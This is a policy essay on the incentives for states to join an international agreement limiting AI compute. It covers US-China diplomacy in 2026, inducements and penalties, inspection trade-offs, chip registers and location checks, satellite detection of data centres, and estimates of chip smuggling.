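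The strength of the argument from shared danger also depends on which danger a government fears most. An AI that escapes human control would hurt both sides, but one that obeys its makers and gives them military dominance would hurt only the side that lost. Fear of that second outcome is a reason to race. MIRI's case should therefore persuade a government that worries mainly about losing control of AI, but it will be less persuasive to one that worries mainly about its rival winning.

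### Different states want different things

Now suppose that A is ahead of B instead of level with it. If both race, A gets 5 and B gets 1 before subtracting the expected cost of a disaster, and 0 and −4 after. A now has to be 75% confident that B will comply before it prefers to limit. B prefers to limit even if it's certain that A will race, because B would probably lose the race and joining it would make a disaster more likely.

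More careful modelling partly supports this. *Safety Not Guaranteed* studies risky technology races between a leader and a follower. If the follower isn't very capable, or the two are only moderately hostile, the follower leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* considers a pact in which the follower gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on how far behind the follower is.

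But a state that is behind in AI may not accept that it is losing. A critic of the AI Futures Project's Plan A estimates the American lead at about eight months and isn't sure whether it will grow or shrink. China already leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and many other technologies. The critic doubts that a confident, rising power would conclude within a few years that it needed one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid decline. A co-author of the plan conceded that this would weaken China's reasons for a deal, but pointed out that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want one.

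That reply is reasonable but incomplete. It implies that the two countries may want an agreement at different times, each when it expects to lose, so they would probably have to sign while both were unsure who would win.

States may also depend on AI to different degrees. The critic imagines a future in which the American economy relies on AI chips more than the Chinese economy does. China could then gain an advantage if both sides shut down their chips, and American officials would anticipate this and object to any deal that made a mutual shutdown easy.

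States that make chips and chip equipment may stay out to protect their exports. The MIRI team names Taiwan and the Netherlands among the countries whose participation matters most. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, dominate the market for the memory these chips need, together with the American company Micron. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea would probably care a lot about what the agreement limits. A cap on the size of training runs might hardly affect their sales, since customers would still buy chips for inference. If the agreement capped the total number of chips, they would lose a large export industry and gain little strategic benefit, because they aren't racing for the lead.

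Most countries have no frontier AI developer, so they have little chance of winning the race but would share in a disaster. That gives them good reason to want other countries to limit AI, but less reason to join an agreement themselves. If the United States and China restrain themselves, these states are safer whether or not they sign, much like the outsiders in Barrett's model. The MIRI team also expects smaller states to hesitate because monitoring is expensive relative to their economies and they have little intelligence capacity of their own.

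Some states could also profit from staying out by hosting data centres or attracting researchers who want to keep working. That business already exists. In November 2026 the US government began requiring licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the aim was to stop Chinese companies from using such chips in other countries' data centres.

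### Why companies would lobby against joining

Companies can change what a government thinks is in its interest. The MIRI team expects companies both inside and outside the agreement to oppose membership. Those inside would have to pay for monitoring and give up some products, and competitors outside could undercut them, so they would ask their governments to stay out or leave. Those outside would lobby to stay there because they could make enormous profits near the limit and wouldn't have to pay for most of the damage they caused. Even cautious companies might oppose membership for fear of competing with reckless ones.

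This argument is based on incentives, without lobbying records to support it. Some incentives also favor limits. A company that slows down alone loses customers, but a rule that binds its competitors equally may do it much less harm. A worried developer might therefore refuse to slow down by itself and still ask governments to slow everyone.

Some developers did something like this in 2026. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reported that Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with him. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*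 (2026).

The promises were smaller than the appeals. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Outsiders might learn a lot this way, but neither pledge caps the compute a company can use. The appeals weaken the prediction that all leading companies would fight a limit, but they don't show how the same companies would lobby over a draft treaty that set a specific limit.

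### Governments' words and commitments in 2026

On 25 September, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a US-China dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. China's State Council confirmed it the next day, calling it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments said they would exchange views on risks and benefits, next by or in November, and set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. These commitments leave both countries free to train whatever they like.

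The plans became a little more specific before the two presidents met again. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to the same article, when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

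Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi asked for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

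The next day Bessent described a firmer-sounding commitment, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the statement that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The agreement matters if both governments honour it, but it restricts military use of AI, not AI development, and a rival would find it hard to check compliance.

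The chip rule, by contrast, had legal force. The United States announced it three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and it took effect on the day the presidents met. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. So the United States was working to keep its lead in compute even as the two governments were agreeing to talk about shared risks.

Trump's position is roughly what the game predicts for a leading state that doubts the danger or its rival's compliance. Xi's position is harder to interpret. A government that was truly afraid of AI would call for coordination, but so would one that was behind and hoped to slow the leader down, and China gives up very little by asking. An offer to limit Chinese training in exchange for an American limit would be better evidence of Beijing's intentions.

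How much the talks can achieve depends on how the two governments see their situation. If they see it as a prisoner's dilemma, talking changes nothing, because each side races whatever the other promises. Talking is more useful if both accept that racing could lead to a shared disaster. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes experiments in which people facing that kind of problem cooperated more readily when they could talk and watch one another. Sharing test results and incident reports might also bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together. But neither Washington nor Beijing could use that information to check whether a data centre in the other's country was running a forbidden training job.

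## What can be offered or withheld to bring states in

A government that gains by staying out of an agreement to limit compute may still join if the members reward joining or penalize refusal. They can offer chips, AI models, money or military protection. They can also restrict trade with outsiders or refuse to sell them chips. Nearly all of these measures affect countries that import AI more than they affect the United States or China.

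### Chips for states that accept supervision

Chip-making countries could sell AI chips only to states that accept outside checks on how they use them. In Belfield's version, the Secure Chips Agreement, an international agency would certify states that regulate large training runs properly, and the suppliers would refuse to export large quantities of the best chips to anyone else. A state that lost its certificate could regain it by complying. Belfield thinks the scheme would need only a small group of active participants, because the key companies are all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

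The offer should appeal most to countries that want big data centres but can't make chips, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Suppliers could also use it repeatedly, because each new generation of chips soon makes the last one uncompetitive, so buyers need to keep buying. But this only holds if buyers are trying to keep up with the frontier. If the agreement stops the frontier from moving, older chips will stay good enough for whatever members may still do, and members will have less need for new ones.

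Engineers might eventually build chips that enforce agreed rules themselves, as described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). Changing the rules would take the signatures of certain key states or of a large majority of members, so even a powerful country could not easily drop them alone. It could still leave gradually by making ordinary chips again, so the scheme would bind countries that import chips more tightly than those that make them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals rely on chip-based metering and enforcement that aren't ready for such use, so no one can offer this yet.

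### The nuclear bargain

The closest precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT). The five states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons, and every other member promised not to acquire any. In return, those other members would share in "equipment, materials and scientific and technological information for the peaceful uses of nuclear energy". *International law and advanced AI* (Baker, 2024) suggests this passage of the treaty as a model for AI. The treaty also threatens to withhold supplies. Under Article III, members may not export nuclear material, or equipment for processing it, to a non-nuclear state unless the material is under international safeguards.

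Nearly every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only North Korea has announced that it was leaving. It's hard to say how much the offer of reactors contributed, because many members did not want a bomb and others had an ally with nuclear weapons to protect them.

India shows how both halves of the bargain can fail. It never joined the treaty, and in 1974 it exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries tightened their rules in response. But in 2008, when the United States wanted closer relations with India, the exporting countries exempted it from the main restriction and let it buy civilian nuclear technology without joining. Members of an AI agreement would be tempted to make similar exemptions whenever an important customer or ally refused to sign.

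AI chips differ from nuclear fuel in what an inspector can measure. In fuel for a typical power reactor, 3 to 5% of the uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while weapons usually need about 90%. Chips for peaceful use have no such measurable difference from chips for prohibited use, so supplying them gives the buyer more of what it would need to cheat.

The NPT also lets some members keep nuclear weapons while forbidding them to the rest, which causes resentment. Belfield admits that his agreement might cause the same resentment. MIRI's draft should cause less, because its training limit would also apply to the United States and China.

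### Sharing models and money

Countries with leading AI companies could offer other countries access to those companies' models. Baker suggests giving members a right to use the most advanced systems for public services and economic development, and help using them. Scholefield and colleagues report the view that this could also appeal to the leading countries, since it might increase their share of the world market.

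In Belfield's plan for a joint project among American allies, the supplier could let members use a central model over the internet or give them copies of its weights. The supplier can switch off remote access if a member cheats. But members know it could also do so during an unrelated quarrel, so they may not give up much in return. Copies of the weights are safer for the recipient, but the supplier can't take them back or easily stop someone from stealing them or training them further.

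Access to shared models could be very valuable if members keep building better systems, as in Belfield's plan. Under the MIRI draft, however, members would share only existing models or ones trained below its compute limit. Many governments can already download capable models for free, including Chinese ones, so this access would give them little reason to sign.

Money works as an incentive for countries that can't use much AI. Before the 2025 AI summit in Paris, its organiser, Anne Bouverot, called for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a separate scheme to pay for computing in developing countries. Payments like these could persuade a poor country to refuse to host unsupervised data centres. But poor countries may have little bargaining power. Belfield likens benefit-sharing under the biodiversity treaties to a deal in which poor countries supply genetic resources, and most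 of them have nothing similar that AI companies need.

A promise to share future profits is harder to believe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question what other states could do if a country with sole control of AI development broke its word. They might be able to do nothing if that country's AI systems gave it a decisive military or economic lead. Annual payments, or data centres located in the recipients' territory, would leave them with something if the promise were broken.

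### Security guarantees

A powerful state could promise to defend a country that accepts the limit. Scher and colleagues include security among the benefits that might draw in other countries. The United States is the obvious country to make this promise, which would matter most to places that already fear a neighbour, such as Taiwan and South Korea. Both are essential to the chip industry, so the promise would be useful even if it persuaded only them.

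Security guarantees fail when the guarantor decides that keeping them is too burdensome. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia later invaded, and the United States and Britain, which had not promised to fight for Ukraine, did not do so. A government that remembers this would want troops or a formal alliance rather than a written promise in an AI treaty.

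Nobody can offer protection of this kind to the United States or China. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against racing to superintelligence, goes further and claims that no realistic commitment between states could change their incentives once they believe their survival is at stake. If so, benefits and guarantees won't bring in the two leading countries. They would join because they feared a race more than they feared limits on their own compute, and because each could see that the other was complying.

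### Trade restrictions and the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, especially the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Article 4 restricts trade with countries that haven't joined, to stop them from benefiting without joining, as they do in Barrett's model. From 1990 members could not buy CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 an amendment also barred members from selling CFCs to them. Members also agreed to stop importing products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, from non-members.

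The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions hurt non-members more as membership grew. Those that used CFCs lost suppliers, and those that exported refrigerators lost customers. A non-member could escape the restrictions by showing that it followed the rules anyway, so the aim was to get countries to comply more than to get them to sign. The protocol took effect only once at least 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no small group had to impose trade restrictions alone.

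Members also offered money. In 1990 they set up a fund of $160 million over three years to help developing countries switch to other chemicals, with another $80 million if China and India joined. Both joined within about two years. Developing countries also got ten extra years to meet the targets. Every country eventually joined. But because members used trade measures, money and delays together, the outcome doesn't show what the trade measures would have achieved alone.

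An AI agreement could copy much of this. Scholefield and colleagues review a proposal for certified states to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, and they expect it to create a strong incentive to join if the United States and China both took part. The European Union could add to the pressure because its market is large, even though it has little of the world's compute. The rule for when the treaty takes effect would need to change, because the United States probably has more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute by itself, so the treaty could take effect without China.

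The harder problem is deciding which goods to stop. Customs officers can look for CFCs in a refrigerator. The Montreal Protocol's members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, and in 1993 concluded that this wasn't feasible. Most goods made with forbidden AI would pose the same problem. Inspectors can't tell from a medicine or a piece of software how much compute was used to train the model that helped design it. Members of an AI agreement could more easily block AI services from companies in non-member countries, but that would punish only countries that export such services.

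The chemical industry could also sell substitutes for CFCs, and some large producers profited from the change, whereas a company forbidden to train a better model could sell only its older ones. The Montreal Protocol's measures worked on countries for which compliance was fairly cheap, and it's doubtful that similar measures would persuade a government that expected AI to decide the balance of power.

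### Whether denying chips still works

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and these restrictions are the main test of whether withholding chips gives leverage. In 2026 Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 and H20 chips to approved Chinese companies, with a 25% tariff, but not its more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the permitted chips. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company had sold $2.4 billion of them in one quarter and gave no reason for stopping.

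Chinese companies evidently still want these chips, since they spent that money on a product two generations behind Nvidia's best. The president of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, said that the November rule on chips in other countries "sets everyone back in China". The Indian Express also describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that their developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips. If the study is right, the developers got around the ban, but they still preferred Nvidia's chips to Chinese ones.

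Evidence on China's own production is thinner. In 2024 Belfield reported that most assessments put Chinese self-sufficiency in advanced chips years or even decades away. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, could produce no more than 200,000 of them that year. At 2025 prices, $2.4 billion would have bought roughly 77,000 H100s, so one quarter's imports may have equalled more than a third of Huawei's output for a year. Chinese production has probably grown since, so the comparison shows only that imports mattered recently.

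Denying China chips hurts it, but further denial is a weak threat because little is left to withhold. Washington already withholds the best chips, and Nvidia has now stopped selling the weaker ones. The United States can still offer to sell again if China accepts a limit. For the offer to work, Beijing has to know what it must do and believe that the sales would follow. But the United States has not tied its controls to a compute limit, and its policy keeps changing. According to dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*, the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the November rule after the Treasury secretary had complained that the Commerce Department was holding up tougher controls.

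The offer would also be dangerous. Those 77,000 H100s, at 40% utilisation, could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in less than six weeks, and nobody could take them back if China broke the agreement. Renting out access to chips would be safer, since the owner of a data centre in Malaysia can disconnect a Chinese customer at any time. The November rule restricts rented access, which may be the easiest kind to supervise and withdraw.

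Withholding American chips from China also gives it more reason to build its own chip industry, and each chip it makes reduces the value of a future American offer. Chinese chips would lack any monitoring features that American designers had added to theirs.

Withholding chips remains a powerful way to pressure countries that can't make their own, as long as the suppliers agree to do it. If China became a large exporter, a country that the United States had cut off could buy from China instead. A coalition led by both countries would remove that option, which is one reason Scher and colleagues believe the two could bring in nearly all other countries.

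### How large a penalty must be

Members also need to keep states from cheating after they join. Suppose that a secret breach is worth 4 to a member, and that the others detect it with probability d and impose a penalty P. The expected penalty is d × P, so deterrence requires:

P ≥ 4 ÷ d

The less likely detection is, the larger the penalty, P, has to be. But inspectors make mistakes. Suppose a compliant member gains 1.5 from joining and faces a 5% risk that the others wrongly punish it. Joining is then worth 1.5 − 0.05 × P.

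| Chance of detecting a breach | Smallest penalty that deters | Value of joining for a compliant member |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 20 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 40 | −0.5 |

When the chance of detecting cheating is 10%, a penalty harsh enough to deter it also drives away honest states. This stops being true once the chance of detection rises above about 13%. Better detection therefore encourages states to join as well as comply, because a milder penalty is enough to deter cheating.

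The formula understates the penalty needed, because a compliant member already has a 5% chance of being punished and cheating raises that chance only to d. The penalty should be at least 4 ÷ (d − 0.05), which is about 9 when d is 50% and 80 when d is 10%. If inspectors caught cheats no more often than they accused compliant members, no penalty would deter cheating.

Inducements that other members can withdraw are more useful to the agreement than those a member keeps after it cheats, because withdrawing them can serve as a penalty. A member that gains only 1.5 from membership loses only 1.5 if expelled, which is too little to deter a breach worth 4 even if detection is certain. Now suppose that chips, models and trade raise the value of membership to 10, and that the others can take all of it away. With a 50% chance of detection, a member that cheats expects to lose 5 through expulsion, which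 is enough by itself to deter the breach. An honest member still expects to gain 9.5.

### What inspections give away

States could improve detection by letting inspectors go wherever they like, but governments rarely agree to this. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that secrecy is the main reason. An inspector who looks for forbidden weapons may also learn where a base is weak or how good the permitted weapons are. A deal therefore needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to use what it has learned to attack or build more arms than to keep the deal. No deal is possible if deterring cheating takes more inspection than the inspected state can safely allow.

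Coe and Vaynman put this into a model. Leaving out their discounting of future payoffs, a state won't cheat if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × B − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret arms programme succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects it. S is the largest reward the deal can offer the state for complying, B is the state's gain from the new weapons compared with being caught and punished, and k is the programme's cost. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, since the deal ends if the programme succeeds or is detected. With invented values of S = 10, B = 40 and k = 1, detection must be at least 22% likely when λ is 10% and at least 63% likely when λ is 20%. Inspection therefore has to be more intrusive when a state could cheat successfully in less time.

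In the 1990s, inspectors looking for banned weapons in Iraq needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question staff of the office that had hidden his weapons programmes. That office also ran his personal security, the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed people on earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to the palaces and the office even though it had ended its weapons programmes by 1996, and American officials took the obstruction as proof of guilt.

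Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but failed to limit aircraft. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies could count them without inspections. Checking aircraft meant inspecting factories that could switch from civilian to military planes, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few supplies it had. These cases show that governments worried about the trade-off between verifying limits and exposing their weaknesses, and captured recordings from Iraq support this. But Coe and Vaynman examined only a few rivalries, though very large ones, so the cases can't show how often this trade-off was the deciding obstacle.

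AI data centres seem hard to inspect without exposing secrets. The same data centre may serve civilian customers and the armed forces, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that inspectors who came only to count chips could learn about its security systems. Companies also have secrets to protect. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets.

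*The Manhattan Trap* accepts that arms control for AI in general would probably fail for this reason, but argues that a ban on developing superintelligence could work because the largest training sites are easy to see from outside and governments could keep military systems in other buildings. States that feared the race enough would also accept some exposure, just as they accept some doubt about compliance in the two-state game. The argument about visible sites fits a high training limit much better than MIRI's lower one, since a small cluster is easy to hide.

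States can also design inspections to reveal less, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they couldn't accept such inspections themselves. They later devised a sensor for the exit of a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence, so inspections seemed less dangerous.

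An equivalent for AI would confirm that a job was permitted without revealing the model or the data. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says chips with built-in rules could make oversight more private. Cryptographers have also developed ways to prove that a computation was done correctly without revealing all of its contents. But the earlier methods examined in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) don't hide a model's architecture (the design of its layers and connections), which companies often treat as highly sensitive. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspector that reports only whether a state has complied, though both sides would have to trust it to protect their secrets and keep out the other's spies.

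## Counting the chips and searching for hidden ones

Inspectors have to know where a country's chips are before they can check what the chips are doing. They would start with a register of every AI chip in the member states, with its owner and location. They would also have to look for chips that a government had left off the register.

### Building the register

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report for MIRI, describes a two-step process in which inspectors locate the chips at a starting date, then keep watching them so that none can leave unnoticed.

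Owners would first declare how many chips they hold, and chip companies would hand over their sales records. If Nvidia's records show 50,000 chips going to a company that declares 45,000, inspectors would know to ask about the other 5,000. Inspectors would also visit data centres, count the chips and put up cameras. They could do this with existing technology, but only if governments let foreign inspectors in.

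After that, the register needs some simple arithmetic:

expected stock = opening stock + chips received − chips exported or destroyed

Suppose a country declares 2 million chips, receives another 500,000 and scraps 100,000. It should then have 2.4 million. If inspectors count 2.38 million, 20,000 are missing. Careless record-keeping might explain a gap of less than 1%, but 20,000 H100s could perform a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months. A register that is 99% accurate therefore could not rule out a large covert project.

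Inspectors could check a random sample of serial numbers rather than every one. If a site declares 100,000 chips and 1% of them are missing or fake, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% are missing or fake, the sample has to be about 3,000 for the same chance. But sampling the declared chips can't reveal a chip that the owner never declared.

The MIRI draft and Plan A would also move chips into monitored data centres, which Astral Codex Ten calls "whitesites". This would make a breach easier to prove, because any large cluster elsewhere would be illegal and inspectors wouldn't have to work out what it was training.

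### One chip's journey

Auditors at the factories of TSMC, Intel and China's SMIC could record each new chip as it leaves, but they could still lose track of chips at several points on the way to a data centre.

When TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, it prints dozens on each silicon wafer, and some of them don't work. A factory could hide working chips by reporting them as rejects. To catch this, auditors could test some of the rejects or compare the number of finished chips with memory deliveries, since each chip needs several stacks of memory. Each working chip gets a serial number and a private key, a secret code that lets it prove its identity over a network.

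Another company builds the chip into a server and sells it, perhaps through a distributor. The sales record is then useful only if it identifies the real buyer. A shell company can buy chips openly and pass them to someone the seller would have refused. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) recommends that exporters search company filings for hidden owners. This can stop a bad sale, but it doesn't show what an approved buyer does with the chips later.

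The server may then spend weeks on ships and in warehouses without power or a network connection, so the chip can't respond to a remote location check. Avellar warns that such checks reveal little at this stage. Inspectors could seal the crates and check them on arrival, but if a crate were missing, they still wouldn't know where it went.

At the data centre, an inspector matches each chip's serial number to the sales record. The record goes out of date when a chip breaks, is sent for repair or changes hands. An owner might also claim to have scrapped a chip that still works, so inspectors would probably want to watch chips being destroyed.

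Chinese-designed chips go through the same stages, but American companies have no sales records for them. Until auditors could inspect Chinese factories, Washington would have to rely on Beijing's declarations and American estimates of output. Beijing, in turn, could ask for Nvidia's sales records but would have to decide whether to believe them.

### Asking a chip where it is

Remote location checks use the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its private key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. Even with a radio signal travelling at the full speed of light, the limit would be 1,500 km. Singapore is about 2,600 km from Shenzhen, so a chip that replies to a server in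 Singapore within 10 milliseconds isn't in Shenzhen.

A slow reply proves much less, because busy networks also cause delays. The method is also too imprecise to show which side of a nearby border a chip is on. But an owner can't make a chip seem closer than it is unless someone extracts its private key and puts it in another device near the server. Scher and Thiergart consider key extraction the main security problem. Each chip has its own key, so a cheat who wanted to move 10,000 chips would have to extract 10,000 keys or find a design flaw that exposes all of them.

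Avellar thinks exporters could start using delay-based checks within about a year, at fairly low cost, because existing chips can prove their identity. Scher and Thiergart expect the method to need new chips, or an extra processor beside each old one, with better protection against tampering. The two reports assume different opponents. Avellar wants to make smuggling more expensive, so a check that some smugglers can beat is still useful. A treaty, however, has to deal with a government that could spend heavily on extracting keys.

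When a reply looks wrong, inspectors can visit the site or ask the operator for a live video tour. A video tour is cheaper than a visit but easier to stage, especially now that AI can produce fake video. Avellar suggests using delay checks routinely and saving visits for suspicious cases.

The technology for estimating a chip's location from such delays is, for now, further along than the institutions that would use it. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software that does this, but customers would choose whether to install it. In July 2026 Avellar still described location checks as something exporters could adopt voluntarily or the US government could require as a condition of export. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make them compulsory for exported advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, is short of money and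 works with outdated technology. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar doubts that would be enough.

### Why MIRI would track chips instead of sites

Scher and Thiergart recommend both keeping a record of millions of chips and searching for secret data centres, but they expect tracking chips to be more reliable. Almost every chip passes through a few factories, while a data centre can be anywhere. Developers can also link several sites and use them as one, so a search for very large buildings could miss a very large training run. MIRI points out in a later summary of the report that a list of data centres would also include many that don't train AI models.

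Relying on a register seems right for chips that haven't been made yet. It is less convincing for chips already in use, because old sales records may be wrong and nobody tracked the chips when they moved. A register also does little good if a government controls a factory and falsifies the factory's records. In both cases, searching for hidden sites might find chips the register missed. Members would therefore need both methods, and they would need the search most at the beginning, when the register is least accurate.

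### What outsiders can see

The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres, which gives some idea of how much a search can find without inspectors. According to its *Methodology*, researchers find sites through company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, then study satellite images and building permits. Rows of cooling units, backup generators and a substation usually distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse of the same size, which mainly has trucks.

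Cooling is the best clue to the amount of computing inside, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI counts the cooling units, estimates how much heat each can remove, and then uses this formula:

power of the computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ overhead

The overhead covers heat from lighting and power supplies. Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model used these figures to estimate a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), which almost exactly matches the capacity implied by the water flow stated in a permit.

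Most sites are harder to assess. Epoch AI thinks its estimates of computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated the site's power at 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of that size. Standard Amazon data centres have no obvious cooling equipment, though a single one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

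Power is also only a rough guide to compute, because some chips do more computation with the same electricity. Epoch AI gives these figures for four of the largest sites. The last column divides power by compute.

| Site | Power of computing equipment (MW) | Compute (H100e) | Kilowatts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.27 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 0.85 |
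| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 | 0.83 |

New Carlisle uses the most power but has less compute than Colossus 2 or Abilene. An inspector who knew only that a site used 100 MW could reasonably guess anything from about 79,000 to 124,000 H100-equivalents.

By late November 2026 the database covered 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of computing equipment. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December that this was 46% of the world's AI compute (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%), up from about 15% in November 2025. A group working mostly from public sources and commercial satellite images can therefore find perhaps half the world's AI compute, though much of what it found is in a country where companies announce their projects and local governments publish permits. A government with spies and better satellites would presumably do better,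 but the owner of a secret site would also try harder to hide it.

Epoch AI says that it could easily miss sites below 100 MW and that together these may hold a lot of compute. On the figures in the table, a single site of that size could hold around 100,000 H100-equivalents, ten times the number needed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in ten months. Satellites will not find a setup as small as the 16 H100-equivalents that the MIRI draft would allow outside monitored sites, because it needs only about 13 to 20 kilowatts, roughly the power of two or three home chargers for electric cars.

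### Two sites seen from above

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines two data centres in detail. The first is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where Khazna announced a 100 MW facility in October 2024. A satellite image from the day before the announcement shows that work had begun, as the company claimed. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows that builders hadn't finished laying the foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its original plan to open by September 2025 was clearly unrealistic.

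The second case is xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which had 200,000 chips. The images show three substations. The local utility had published the capacity of one, about 150 MW, so the study assumed that another of about the same size had the same capacity, which the utility later confirmed. Epoch AI had estimated from the cooling equipment that the whole site used between 200 and 500 MW. The expected figure was 300 MW.

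Aerial photographs had also shown 35 gas turbines at Colossus in April 2025, although according to the study xAI's permits covered only 15. After public complaints the company began removing the extra turbines, and in October a satellite image showed 12. This is a small example of how a treaty might work, with outsiders comparing what they can see with what is allowed, and the company changing its behaviour when someone objects.

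In both cases, though, the researchers already knew where to look. The study says that satellite images work better for following construction than for finding new sites. Once a building is finished, little changes on the outside except the cars in the car park. Other researchers have objected that images can't show how many chips a building contains or what type they are. The study accepts this but argues that rough estimates of capacity are still useful. Satellites are therefore a good way to check what a country declares under a treaty, but a poor way to prove that it has declared everything.

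### Chips that have already gone missing

American export controls give some idea of how many chips can escape a system of records when buyers have a strong reason to evade it. Estimates of smuggling to China vary widely. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. For this work, CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS warns that these data are patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can list chips that don't exist or that another seller has already listed.

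A later estimate is much higher. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000 of it. The rest, more than half, depends on assumptions about how much smuggling goes undetected.

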